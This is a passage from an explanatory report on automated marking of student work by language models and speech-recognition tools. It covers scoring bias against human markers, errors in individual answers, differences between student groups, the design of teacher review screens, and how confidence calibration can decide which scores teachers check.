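Claude Opus 4.6 gave the Saudi exam higher marks than human markers did, while its successor, Opus 5.5, gave the statistics projects much lower ones. The task, rubric and human markers differed as well as the model, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal. Even the same model can mark above humans on one task and below them on another. AlGhamdi's review of earlier research includes a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 marked master's-level exam answers about 3 percentage points higher than teachers did, and another in which it marked English-language test essays well below official examiners.

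The bias in automated scores can also differ between criteria on the same essay. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared scores from five freely downloadable models with human scores. On essays by English learners, the best of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, scored grammar about one point too low on a five-point scale but cohesion only 0.12 points too low. Correcting only the total score would still mislead the student about what to improve.

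Scoring errors also depend on the instructions given to the software. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) used six versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to mark 28 university exams in discrete mathematics. Under the first instructions, which required complete justification, the models sometimes deducted too many points and missed valid partial reasoning. Under more liberal instructions, which gave credit for sound ideas despite imperfect notation, the average error in exam totals fell for all six models, for example from 12.7 to 8.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

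That was still a large error, since only about 30 points separated the best and worst human totals. Gemini's correlation with the human totals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.34, so its marks were closer on average but ranked students less accurately. Because the researchers wrote the liberal instructions after seeing problems in preliminary marking, the improvement might be smaller on another exam.

A school can measure the lean with an audit sample. The teacher should mark the scripts before seeing the automated scores, then average the differences for each criterion. Large leans can be detected with few scripts. In most of the combinations of model, criterion and instructions that Kucia and colleagues tested, 10 or fewer essays were enough. But one combination needed 1,460, and in two others the researchers could not detect a lean even with all the essays they had. Measuring the size of a lean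 takes more scripts than detecting it. After AlGhamdi's first 20 papers, the lean could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.35 to 1.01 marks. In the invented class above, the low end of that range would give about 5 students the wrong grade, and the high end about 15.

If the software marks too high or too low by a consistent amount, the school can adjust every mark by that amount. This would work fairly well for the Saudi exam, where the software ranked students accurately. But adding 48 points to GPT-6 Sol's marks would correct the class average and still leave many individual projects with the wrong mark.

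The correction may stop working when the vendor changes the model. On Alexander's projects, a switch from Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6 Sol would have lowered the average by 38 points with the same students and rubric. AlGhamdi fixed the model version and turned off updates to prevent such changes during the study. Schools that use a vendor's online service may not have that option, so it helps to keep a set of teacher-marked scripts and rescore them with the software after each update.

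### Errors in individual answers

Handwriting causes errors that a teacher can usually find by looking at the scan. In AlGhamdi's study, one student circled the right answer, crossed it out and circled a wrong one. The software counted the crossed-out circle and gave the mark, although it handled the same kind of correction properly elsewhere on that paper. On another paper it gave full marks for an incorrect drawing, apparently because of a note the student had written beside it.

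Answers that use the right vocabulary without explaining anything are harder to catch because they look plausible. One question asked how shades of grey in an image control the appearance of a surface. The software credited answers that used words such as "smooth" and "rough" but did not explain how the shades produced the effect. Another question asked students to respond to a friend's misleading advice about screen refresh rates, and the software tended to reward correct definitions that ignored the advice. Weighted kappa was only 0.26 and 0.15 on the two parts of that question. A reviewer needs to check whether the answer does what the question requires.

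Software can also score valid answers too low. A rubric written before an exam may leave out a correct method that some students use, and software that follows the rubric strictly may give them no marks. Sapkota and Murshed recommend trying the rubric on a sample of real answers and revising it before marking the rest. When a strong student gets a surprisingly low mark, a teacher should check the method as well as the final answer.

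Vague criteria leave more of the judgement to the software. Olivos, Kamelski and Ascui-Gac (2025), in *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course*, used two versions of GPT-4o to mark 70 handwritten exams. Without model answers, both versions gave higher marks than the human markers, and the correlations were only moderate. Agreement with the human markers improved when the software had model answers. However, Kucia and colleagues found that full rubric descriptions improved single overall scores but usually worsened agreement when the software had to score several criteria at once.

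The comment needs its own check because it can disagree with the mark, even though the model writes both. Students in Washington state noticed this when they got warm praise with low scores. A useful test is whether the comment explains every lost mark. A comment that matches its mark can still be wrong, as on the surface question, where the software's comments also treated the right words as evidence of understanding. AlGhamdi judged 95% of the comments on the first 20 papers accurate, but each paper had 20 comments, so on average one per paper was wholly or partly wrong. When students lost marks on the drawing, only 3 of 11 comments were fully accurate.

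### Differences between groups of students

A tendency to score too high or too low can also affect some groups more than others. The best-known example tested GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced. In a June 2024 draft, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS compared GPT-4o's scores with expert human scores on 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. The Hechinger Report published the main results. On a six-point scale, GPT-4o averaged 2.8 and the human raters 3.7. Although it was not given the students' race, GPT-4o scored Asian American students about 1.1 points below the human raters, compared with about 0.9 for White, Black and Hispanic students.

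The researchers could not explain the extra penalty. It may have arisen because GPT-4o almost never gave top marks, awarding three sixes while the human raters awarded 732. Asian American students had the highest human scores in this collection, so a shortage of top marks would lower their scores the most. The averages cannot show whether this accounts for the whole gap. To find out, researchers would need to compare students from different groups whose essays had the same human score.

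Huang and Wilson compared automated and human scores for children who were learning English and for other children. After accounting for the human score, they found that being an English learner explained an additional 1% to 2% of the variation in how far the models' total scores differed from it. The effect was small but statistically significant for all three models. The models' scores also agreed less closely with the human scores for English learners. With GPT-4o, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.67 for these children and 0.74 for the others. An older scoring program that did not use a generative model had a wider gap, with 0.69 for English learners and 0.80 for the others.

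Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, used a specially trained version of Google's Gemma 3 to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English test. The model put 78% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the official scores, and almost all the rest in a neighboring band. But its scores were still biased by amounts that varied with the writer's first language.

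Which groups of students a program will score too high or too low is no easier to predict than whether it will score the whole class too high or too low. A 2012 study cited by The Hechinger Report found that e-rater, an earlier ETS program, tended to score TOEFL essays by students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong too high. Hiding names may not remove such differences. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models picked up signs of a student's background from writing style alone. A school with enough marked work should therefore check whether scores are too high or too low for each group, as well as for the whole class.

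### Human markers disagree too

Defenders of automated marking argue, with some justification, that human marks are a poor standard of truth. When two trained raters marked 57 of the essays in Huang and Wilson's study on a scale from 6 to 30, they gave the same total only 28% of the time. GPT-4o at its best came fairly close to that rate, matching the first rater exactly on 20% of essays. But the two raters' disagreements were mostly small, and their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.91, well above GPT-4o's 0.72.

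Human markers are also biased and inconsistent. Olivos and colleagues cite research showing that teachers mark with racial and gender bias, apply different standards before and after lunch, and become less consistent over long sessions. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* notes that human essay scores differed between racial groups even though the raters had been trained to avoid bias. It adds that these differences may partly reflect real inequities in American schooling. Unequal averages therefore do not prove that human or software markers are biased.

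*GPT-4 shows comparable performance to human examiners in ranking open-text answers* (2025) found that GPT-4 ranked answers by quality as reliably as trained examiners but was slightly weaker at awarding points.

A constant bias in automated scores can still do harm because one product can apply it to every class, whereas teachers have different standards, so their errors partly cancel out across a school. A constant bias is easier to correct than errors that vary with a teacher's mood, but only if somebody measures it. Marking an audit sample before looking at the automated scores can also expose the teacher's own mistakes, as it did for the eight marks that AlGhamdi raised.

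## What the review screen should show

A good review screen breaks the score into parts small enough to check and puts each part next to the student's own words. A teacher who sees only "45/100" can accept the number or guess at a better one. To justify a different score, the teacher has to find where the software went wrong, and the screen's layout largely determines how long that takes.

The research behind this advice is fairly limited, consisting mostly of interviews, small design workshops and logs of what reviewers clicked. These studies show which features people use and like, but seldom whether those features help reviewers catch wrong scores.

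### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

| Element | What it is for | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The student's recording, essay or script | Checking whether the score fits the work | Logic: nobody can check a score without it |
| The evidence behind each judgement | Seeing whether the software looked in the right place | Interviews with reviewers |
| A judgement on each word or criterion | Finding which part of a total is wrong | Interviews and logs of corrections |
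| The confidence score and its meaning | Knowing how often similar judgements were wrong | Mostly design opinion |
| The exact rubric the software used | Seeing whether it applied the intended standard | Interviews, and fewer corrections on an assignment with clearer rubrics |
| Earlier work | Noticing a result that is odd for this student | Interviews and design opinion |
| A control to change each item | Correcting one error without rescoring everything | Logs of corrections |

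The confidence score is the hardest of these to display well. If the software gives a word 64 out of 100, a teacher may read that as a 64% chance that the word is right. That reading is correct only if someone has checked the scores against human marks and found that they match. A more useful display would report how listeners judged similar words, for example that they accepted 80 of the last 100 words that scored between 60 and 70. It would also show the threshold used to turn the score into a mark.

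*The X-AIssessment Assistant* (Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which educators found little value in confidence numbers without further information. The paper's prototype, built at KU Leuven for marking university essays, shows a small graph next to each score. A button below it opens an explanation of where the confidence came from and suggestions about where human judgement matters most. The researchers chose a graph because seven interface design specialists advised them to avoid numbers. That advice was an opinion about clarity, and an undefined colour can mislead a teacher as easily as an undefined number. Schools may also want to use confidence to decide which scores a teacher must check, but that requires proof that low-confidence scores are wrong more often.

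The review screen should show earlier work for comparison. In *CoGrader*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed six university instructors about marking project reports. The instructors usually skimmed the whole pile, picked a few reports as benchmarks, and went back to change early grades as their sense of the class developed. The researchers' software therefore lets instructors choose benchmark reports and compares the others with them. For a young reader, the teacher can compare a new recording with an older one. Amira Learning's *Measure Oral Reading Skills Using Fast and Flexible Advanced Speech Recognition Technology* describes an archive of recordings and a place for the teacher's notes. A teacher who can hear that the child also said "wain" for "rain" last month has a good reason to overrule the software. Showing old marks is riskier because they may lead the teacher to expect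 the same mark again.

The order of these items may also matter, because seeing the AI's score first can pull the teacher's own judgement towards it. One of the seven teaching assistants who tried the Leuven prototype wanted the teacher to score before the AI. The researchers now propose a version that displays the two scores side by side and lets the teacher hide the AI's.

### Reviewing a child's reading

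For a recorded passage, the screen should show the printed text with a mark on every word. Clicking a word should play the recording from slightly before it, so the teacher also hears any hesitation or first attempt.

Microsoft's Reading Progress comes close to this. Its menu has a "Jump to word" command, and a keyboard shortcut takes the teacher to the next marked error and plays the recording from there. Microsoft says teachers can also change the pronunciation sensitivity while reviewing. This is useful when the software misjudges a child throughout a passage. The shortcut saves time on false alarms, but it skips errors the software missed, so teachers still have to play the whole passage to find those.

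The screen should also show the word the software recognised. A teacher learns very little from seeing "rain" in red. If the software recognised "wain", the cause may be the child's articulation, whereas "ran" suggests a misread vowel. Microsoft's guide describes coloured error types on the passage but no display of the recognised words. Speech verification produces no transcript, so a tool that uses it would have to show the confidence score and the threshold instead. This recommendation rests on practical reasoning from the kinds of error these tools make. Seeing "ran" might make the teacher more likely to hear "ran", so it seems sensible to play the recording of the word before showing what the software recognised.

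Skipped words need a different mark from misread ones. Suppose a child reads the first 60 words of a 100-word passage, misreads three of them and then presses the "next" button too early. The child read 95% of the attempted words correctly, but software that counts the other 40 as errors will report 57%. EPS Learning tells teachers that large red sections may mean the child skipped text or moved on too early, and recommends a new assessment if too much is missing. The company's practice program handles this better by using different colours for correct, incorrect, unread and flagged words, according to *Reading Assistant Practice Scoring Screen*.

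The review screen should mark self-corrections separately and show both attempts, so that the teacher can apply the school's rule on whether the final attempt counts. Reading Progress lists self-correction as an error type, although a teacher may not consider it an error.

A warning about a bad recording is most useful while the child is still there. Amira Learning (2026) described a check that identifies the likely cause of an audio problem, such as distorted speech or a microphone with heavy static. The teacher can listen to the recording, test the microphone and confirm that the problem is fixed. The child then restarts the affected part of the test. *Assess Sub-Test Audio Monitoring* (2026), a notice from HMH, an educational publisher that offers Amira, says that the test pauses at the end of the affected part. The check may miss a brief noise, such as a slammed door, so the screen still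 needs a way to leave a single word unscored. The check also would not help a child whose clear speech the software misjudges.

When the teacher corrects a word, the totals should change at once. In the Literably report described earlier, a child read 54 words in a minute, three of them marked as misread. If a teacher listened and marked two of those three correct, the rate would rise only from 51 to 53 words correct per minute, but accuracy would go from 94% to 98%. With the old and new totals side by side, the teacher could see whether a disputed word affects any decision. Reading Progress recalculates as the teacher works, and EPS Learning's program updates the child's progress report after an edit.

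Teachers also need to know whether the AI or a teacher produced each score. Summit K12's *How to Overwrite AI Scoring on Recordings ELPAC* covers speaking practice for California's test of English learners. A green bar labels each automatic score and opens the rubric. When the teacher saves a new score, the label disappears and the average updates, so changed scores look different from unchanged ones. A separate label for scores that a teacher checked and kept would be just as useful, because without it a confirmed score looks the same as the score for a recording nobody has heard.

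### Written reports on young readers

Many teachers will read a summary, possibly written by a language model, before they look at individual words. SERDA (Speech Enabled Reading Diagnostics App), a Dutch tool that van der Velde evaluated, is a useful test of such summaries. It measures accuracy and speed on word lists and passages, along with pauses, volume and pitch. The researchers used these measures to assign each child to one of six profiles. For example, "Accurate Readers" make relatively few mistakes but read slowly, while "Context Readers" do better on stories than on separate words.

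A report for the teacher names the child's profile, explains it, lists where the child differs markedly from others with the same profile, and suggests what to teach next. Van der Velde compared four versions of the report for each of 40 children. A person wrote one, using a template developed with a reading expert. A language model wrote the other three, one from the child's data alone, one from the data and the template, and one from the data, the template and 20 finished examples. Two reading experts rated all 160 texts from 0 to 5 and counted the mistakes.

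| Version | Readability | Coherence | Teaching advice | Mistakes per text | Words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 0.03 | 186 |
| Model: data only | 3.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.51 | 74 |
| Model: data and template | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.38 | 89 |
| Model: data, template and examples | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.86 | 71 |

The model's reports were shorter and easier to read, but they left things out and often gave vague advice, such as recommending "multi-sensory reading strategies". Using examples improved the advice, but those reports also had the most mistakes. The mistakes became less frequent towards the end of the batch. Between a fifth and a quarter of all the texts contained at least one mistake, and hardly any of those were human-written.

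Most of the mistakes in the version with examples came from mixing up the measures when describing how a child differed from the profile, though the teaching advice that followed sometimes fitted the child's real scores anyway. A teacher can't detect these mistakes from the prose, which reads smoothly either way, so the screen would have to show the actual score next to each statement about the child. Each score would also need a link to the recording, because the scores contain errors too, especially on the word lists.

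The profile names can mislead too. SERDA does not yet have norms, which are the typical scores for each grade that a child's results could be compared with. Van der Velde points out that a child can be an "Accurate Reader" while reading poorly for their age, if their accuracy is clearly better than their speed. A teacher who sees only the label could easily take it as praise. Van der Velde does not consider SERDA ready for classroom use, and argues that teachers should keep assessing reading themselves so they remain able to correct such a system.

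### Reviewing an essay in FeedbackWriter

FeedbackWriter is the best-documented review screen for writing. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* describes 20 sessions held with five experienced teaching assistants on an economics course before the tool was built. The assistants read each essay through, then took the rubric items one at a time. For each item, they searched for the relevant sentences, decided whether these met the requirement and wrote a comment. This meant switching between three or four browser tabs. During the sessions, several assistants realised they had overlooked a student's mistake or a passage that deserved credit.

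The screen follows the same steps, with the essay on the left and the rubric items on the right. The software highlights the sentences relevant to each item. Selecting an item scrolls the essay to its highlighted sentences, and selecting a highlight scrolls to the item. A coloured checkbox shows whether the software has marked the requirement as satisfied or missing. If the assistant reverses that marking, the suggested comment changes from a question about what is missing to praise, or the reverse. This should prevent some of the conflicts between score and comment that students in Tian and colleagues' pilot complained about.

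Each item comes with two suggested comments, one that the AI writes for this essay and one from a stock of comments that the instructors used in previous terms. The score starts empty, and so does the box for the final comment, which the researchers left blank to discourage assistants from relying too heavily on the AI. The student sees only what the assistant inserts or writes. For a revised essay, the screen also shows what the student added and deleted, along with the assistant's comment on the first draft.

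Having two suggestions was useful because they had different strengths. Assistants found the AI's comments specific and well phrased, but trusted the instructors' stock comments to match the course's requirements. Neither was always enough. One student called two products "substitutes" where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption". The AI's comment was too general to reveal the problem, so the assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, assistants sometimes replaced several small comments with one broad one. A screen that ties every comment to a single criterion would make this harder.

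### Which controls the assistants used

The logs cover 703 essays.

| Action | Times |
|---|---:|
| Inserted an AI comment | 3,141 |
| Reversed a judgement | about 2,000 or 2,747 |
| Inserted a stock comment | 1,348 |
| Edited a comment after inserting it | 806 |
| Asked for a new AI comment | 230 |
| Moved a highlight | 11 |

The article's average per essay implies about 2,000 reversals, or 8% of all judgements, but it also reports a total of 2,747, or 11%.

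Assistants corrected judgements far more often than highlights. They explained that judgements counted towards the student's score, while highlights only helped them find the right passage. Once they had found it, they gained nothing by moving the highlight. They rarely asked for another AI comment because editing the first one was quicker than reading and assessing a second.

The figure of 11 is therefore weak evidence of whether the highlights were accurate, and a developer would be wrong to treat the thousands of untouched ones as approved. Removing highlights would also be a mistake, because assistants did read them. One described reading the highlighted sentences and the surrounding text to work out why the software had disagreed. The review screen needs to show highlights, but it can probably leave out a control for adjusting them.

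The rubric's wording may have greatly affected the number of corrections. Assistants reversed 4.74 judgements per first draft on the first assignment and 0.67 on the second. The researchers attribute the drop to clearer rubrics, which they developed with the instructors. One item originally required students to explain that farmers need water to produce, while the new version also accepted an analysis of farmers as consumers of water. But the second assignment also had a different topic and a different group of assistants, so the rubrics may not explain the whole drop. Still, a reviewer who sees only a shortened rubric can't tell whether the software applied the full one.

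Assistants preferred software that was too strict to software that was too lenient. When the software marked an item as missing, they could look for the evidence. One assistant said of lenient scoring, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." A screen can reduce this risk by showing the evidence for satisfied items as prominently as for missing ones.

The assistants also said that they formed their own judgement before checking the software's. The logs can't confirm this, and one comparison raises some doubt. When an expert scored 60 of the course's essays, the same scoring method's results differed from the expert's on about 15% of items, more than the 8% or 11% that assistants reversed. The figures cover different sets of essays, and the expert may have made mistakes too, but the gap means assistants may have let some wrong judgements stand.

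Students revised their essays better with feedback from FeedbackWriter than with feedback that assistants wrote without AI. But the comparison group's screen had nearly the same layout, without the AI's suggestions, so the trial tested the suggestions and not the design. It doesn't show whether the highlights helped or whether the empty box made assistants think harder. The box did not stop them from copying, since they left about four-fifths of the inserted comments unedited.

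### Class dashboards

Teachers can use a class dashboard to decide which children need help and what to teach next, but it is a poor place to review scores because it combines many of them and usually leaves out the evidence. School Library Journal (2021) described the Reading Progress dashboard as showing accuracy, correct words per minute, types of error and the class's most challenging words.

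An average can look plausible even when one of the scores behind it is doubtful. Suppose a child's last three readings are scored at 64, 66 and 41 words correct per minute, and the third recording was faulty. The average is 57, so a dashboard that marks children yellow below 60 and green from 60 upwards will show this child in yellow, although the two good recordings average 65. In a class of 25, the error lowers the class average by only about a third of a word per minute, which is too little to notice.

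A systematic error is harder still to notice because it looks like a finding about the class. If the software often marks correct readings of a word as wrong, that word will rise to the top of the list of challenging words. An essay tool that scores grammar a point too low will make the whole class look weak in grammar. The teacher may then plan a lesson to fix a weakness the students don't have.

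More detail on the review screen does not necessarily help. *Learning to read technically with ASR* describes a reading app being studied by NOLAI, a Dutch laboratory for AI in education. The app's dashboard tracks progress by word and by individual sound. Software can make many errors on individual sounds, as Dong and colleagues' screener did, so some of the patterns on such a dashboard could come from the software's errors rather than the student's reading.

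Even accurate dashboards can be hard to use. In *Primary School Teacher Perspectives on Effective Dashboard Use in the Classroom*, van Kessel, Molenaar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 teachers who used dashboards daily, and noted that many teachers struggle to draw conclusions from student data. One response is to add advice to the dashboard. Researchers at Utrecht University compared a dashboard that only displayed data with one that also advised teachers on self-regulated learning, or how children plan and monitor their own work. In their summary, *Teacher dashboards to support primary school students’ SRL skills*, they report the preliminary result that the advice significantly influenced what teachers planned to teach. Accurate scores therefore matter more when a dashboard gives advice, since teachers seem likely to act on the advice whether or not the scores support it.

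A dashboard could make doubtful scores visible by showing next to each average how many of its scores a teacher has checked and how many recordings the software could not score. Amira's grid already has a grey box for skills that it cannot assess. The recording behind each score should also be easy to reach. In EPS Learning's *How to Listen to a Student Recording*, a teacher starting from the dashboard has to open the reports menu, choose the progress report, select the student's name and find a table further down the page. A teacher will do that for a score that looks wrong, but probably not for one that looks fine. These are design opinions, though they would be easy to test.

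### Whether explanations help

Many tools now add a written reason to each score. A reason helps if it points the teacher to something they can check, such as a sentence in the essay. It can also merely make the score sound more convincing. Language models write fluent reasons for wrong scores as well as right ones, as they did on the Saudi exam.

Keulemans and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations in their prototype do not show how the model arrived at a score. The explanations include numbered references to the course materials, which the teacher can preview, and the teacher must accept or edit the score on every criterion. The seven teaching assistants who tried the prototype appreciated the explanations in principle, but four of them worried about the amount of reading, and they agreed that they would not use a tool that took longer than marking by hand. The concern is realistic,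 since five explanations of 60 words each for 150 students come to 45,000 words, or about three hours of reading.

Information about accuracy did not always change their minds either. Three of the seven assistants considered the AI most useful for form, such as language and referencing style, and one said of those scores that "you can almost blindly accept" them. The prototype's report on past agreement between the AI and human markers showed lower agreement on language than on content, but the assistants kept their preference after the researchers told them this. Seven people in one session can't establish a general rule, but this suggests that showing an accuracy figure on the screen may not be enough.

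Researchers testing whether explanations improve teachers' judgement have to include some wrong scores. In a hypothetical set of 100 automated scores, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, teachers keep 70 of the right scores and correct 8 of the wrong ones, so 78 students end up with the right score. With explanations, teachers trust the software more. They keep 78 of the right scores but correct only 4 of the wrong ones, so 82 students end up with the right score. Overall accuracy rises even though teachers catch half as many errors, and an experiment that reports only overall accuracy, or only trust, would miss this.

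*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a registered trial that could separate the two effects. The researchers planned to recruit about 1,500 schoolteachers to grade short examples of student work in an online survey. Some teachers would see no AI grade, some would see only the AI grade, and some would see the same grade with a one-sentence reason and brief context about the task and rubric. Some of the AI grades would be deliberately wrong, so the researchers could measure how often teachers accept correct grades and reject wrong ones. They also planned to ask teachers about trust, fairness and workload.

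The trial's registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results, although the researchers expected to finish by January 2026. Their published experiment, *Why do experts miss AI’s errors* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), instead tests whether experts treat a wrong score differently when it is labelled as coming from AI rather than a person. Results from the registered trial would be the most direct evidence so far on whether a short explanation helps teachers reject a wrong grade. They would not show whether the context or the reason made the difference, because teachers in the third group see both.

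## Choosing which scores a teacher must check

Teachers rarely have time to check every automated score carefully, so a school has to decide which ones they review. On current evidence, a sensible policy is to check low-confidence scores, totals near a grade boundary, and a random sample of the rest. The sample is necessary because software can assign high confidence to a wrong score. On one physics exam, such cases probably made up most of the software's large errors.

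| Policy | Main strength | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check everything | Every error has a chance of correction | Errors that a tired or trusting teacher overlooks |
| Check low-confidence scores | Finds many errors per hour, if confidence is informative | Confident errors |
| Check scores near a cut-off | Targets errors that could change a grade | Errors so large that the total lands far from the cut-off |
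| Check where repeated runs disagree | Needs no human marks to set up | Mistakes the software makes every time |
| Check a random sample | Estimates the error rate of everything released | Nearly every error outside the sample |

### When a check is worth the time

A check makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost. Let p be the chance that a score is wrong, f the chance that the reviewer fixes a wrong score, h the harm of releasing one, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected harm is p × h. With a check, it falls to p × (1 − f) × h, but the school pays c. The check is therefore worthwhile when

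p × f × h > c

A school can compare the harm of a wrong score with the time a check takes by measuring both in minutes of teacher time. Suppose the school would spend 30 minutes to prevent one wrong score, a check takes two minutes, and reviewers fix 70% of the wrong scores they look at. If a score has a 12% chance of being wrong, checking it is worth about 2.5 minutes (0.12 × 0.7 × 30), which is more than the check takes. If the chance is 3%, checking is worth only about 0.6 minutes, so it doesn't justify the time.

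The rule does not account for reviewers changing correct scores to incorrect ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses a similar calculation for business documents and counts reviewer errors as part of the loss that remains after review. For school marking, this means subtracting (1 − p) × g × h from the left side, where g is the chance that a reviewer makes a correct score wrong. The correction matters most for high-confidence scores, since nearly all of them are correct.

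### An example with 120 answers

Suppose a tool marks 120 short answers and sorts them into three confidence levels. The error rates here are invented.

| Confidence | Answers | Share wrong | Expected errors | Errors fixed if a teacher checks all | Checks per error fixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 80 | 3% | 2.4 | 1.7 | 48 |
| Medium | 25 | 12% | 3.0 | 2.1 | 12 |
| Low | 15 | 35% | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4 |
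| All | 120 | 9% | 10.7 | 7.5 | 16 |

A teacher who checks the 40 medium- and low-confidence answers sees about 8 of the 11 errors. If the teacher fixes 70% of those, about 5 errors remain in the whole set. Checking all 120 answers and fixing errors at the same rate leaves about 3. The extra 80 checks remove fewer than two more errors.

If each check takes two minutes, a teacher spends about 8 minutes for each error fixed in the low group, 24 minutes in the medium group and 95 minutes in the high group. For a practice quiz, a school might check only the low group. For an exam that decides whether a student passes a course, preventing one wrong score may be worth 95 minutes of checking, and the teacher should check everything.

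Even then, the benefit of checking everything depends on the teacher staying careful. If the teacher became less attentive over 120 answers and the share of errors fixed fell from 70% to below about 54%, checking them all would leave more errors than checking 40 properly. The benefit would also nearly disappear if the teacher wrongly changed just 2% of the right scores, because the two policies would then leave about 5.5 and 5.4 wrong scores. Schools therefore need to know how well their reviewers perform before they assume that more checking is better.

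### Whether 90% confidence means 90% right

The example assumes that the school knows how often the scores in each group are wrong. A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches the actual success rate, so that the software is right on about 90% of the answers it scores with 90% confidence.

A school can test this on about 100 of its own answers. A teacher marks a random selection without seeing the automated scores, then groups the answers by the software's confidence and counts how many scores were right. The result might look like this:

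| Average confidence | Answers | Software right | Share right | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 50 | 46 | 92% | 3 points |
| 85% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 15 points |
| 70% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20 points |

Researchers plot the first column against the fourth in a *reliability diagram*, where a calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. They also average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, to get the *expected calibration error*. Here it is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 20, or 10 points. The software is overconfident, so the teacher should treat a stated 85% as closer to 70%.

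A sample of 100 answers is enough to show this much overconfidence, but too small to show that the top group is safe to leave unchecked. With 4 errors in 50 answers, that group's true error rate could plausibly be from 2% to 19%.

A tool can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which scores to check. If it is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every answer, the teacher has no reason to check one score before another. To help the teacher choose, its confidence must also be higher for right scores than for wrong ones.

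*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties with seven freely downloadable language models, which judged whether each answer in chemistry, science and electronics met a requirement. It compared three sources of confidence: a number the model gave when prompted, the share of five runs that gave the same verdict, and the probability the model assigned to the word "yes" or "no". The prompted number had the lowest average calibration error, 17 points against 23 for each of the others. But even for the best-calibrated model, a right verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one only about 67% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

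Most of the confidence values were also high, with 86% of the reported numbers and word probabilities above 0.8 and fewer than 1% below 0.2. A teacher who set the threshold at the midpoint of 0.5 would check almost none of the scores. It is safer to look at the spread of confidence values first, then set a threshold that sends, for example, the least confident third of scores to the teacher.

The best source of confidence may differ between tools. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, adjusted each source against human marks before comparing them. In their test, agreement between runs had an average error of 3 points, against 5 for the reported number, but agreement was off by 28 points in its worst confidence range. A low average can hide a range of scores that a teacher should not trust, so it is worth looking at the whole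 table.

### How much marking the software saved

Recent experiments show that confidence can separate better scores from worse ones, but strict accuracy targets leave most of the work to people.

Cong and colleagues used 4,562 short science answers and a small open model from OpenAI. They combined the three sources of confidence with the answer's length and a measure of how mixed the human marks were for similar answers. This last measure flags ambiguous answers even when the model's confidence is high. They fitted the combination on 10% of the answers, which people had marked, and tested it on the rest.

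In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) trained a model on past marked answers, recalibrated its confidence and released only the scores with confidence above a threshold. They then used human marks for the other answers as new training data. They simulated this step with existing marks, so no teacher took part.

Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, instead compared the AI's scores with statistical predictions. GPT-5 marked the work of 342 students at ETH Zürich, a Swiss university. A statistical model predicted each student's score on an item from the student's other scores and the item's difficulty. If GPT-5's score was far from the prediction, a person would mark the item. In a stricter version, a person would also mark every item to which GPT-5 had given no credit.

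| Experiment | Scores released without human marking | Quality of released scores | Comparison |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues | 60% | 90% correct | 70% correct with no selection |
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, two models | 12% and 20% | 95% correct | 79% correct with no selection |
| Raikote and colleagues, data-mining exam | 35% | Weighted kappa 0.88 | 0.54 for the held-back scores |
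| Raikote and colleagues, engineering answers | 45% | Weighted kappa 0.84 | 0.42 for the held-back scores |
| Kortemeyer and colleagues, looser setting | 81% | R² 0.89 | 0.85 with no selection |
| Kortemeyer and colleagues, stricter setting | about 30% | R² 0.95 | 0.85 with no selection |

(R² is the square of the correlation between automated and human totals.)

The savings are smaller than they look because people also had to mark the first 10% of answers in Cong and colleagues' test, so the software saved about 54% of the marking. Nearly 250 of the released scores, or one in ten, were still wrong. That error rate might be acceptable for practice work with quick feedback, but hardly for an exam.

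*CHiL(L)Grader* reports in its summary expert-level agreement, defined as a weighted kappa of at least 0.80, on 35% to 65% of answers across three collections, but its detailed results support this for only two of them. On primary-school science questions that the model had not seen in training, kappa for the released scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.76. Kappa for the data-mining exam was 0.88, but this is based on only about 46 released answers.

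The engineering result shows how much the threshold matters. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the share of scores the tool released from 90% to 45% and increased kappa from 0.67 to 0.84. The researchers compared the two settings on the same test answers, which tends to overstate the better one's performance. A school should choose its threshold on one set of marked answers and confirm it on another.

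Confidence adjustments from another school are unlikely to carry over. Raikote and colleagues had to raise confidence on the data-mining exam and lower it on the other two collections to calibrate it. Local marks may also explain why Cong and colleagues could release 60% of scores at 90% accuracy, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, who used the models' confidence without local adjustment, could release only about 20% at that level with their best-calibrated model. This is only a likely explanation, because the models and answer sets also differed.

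### Confident errors

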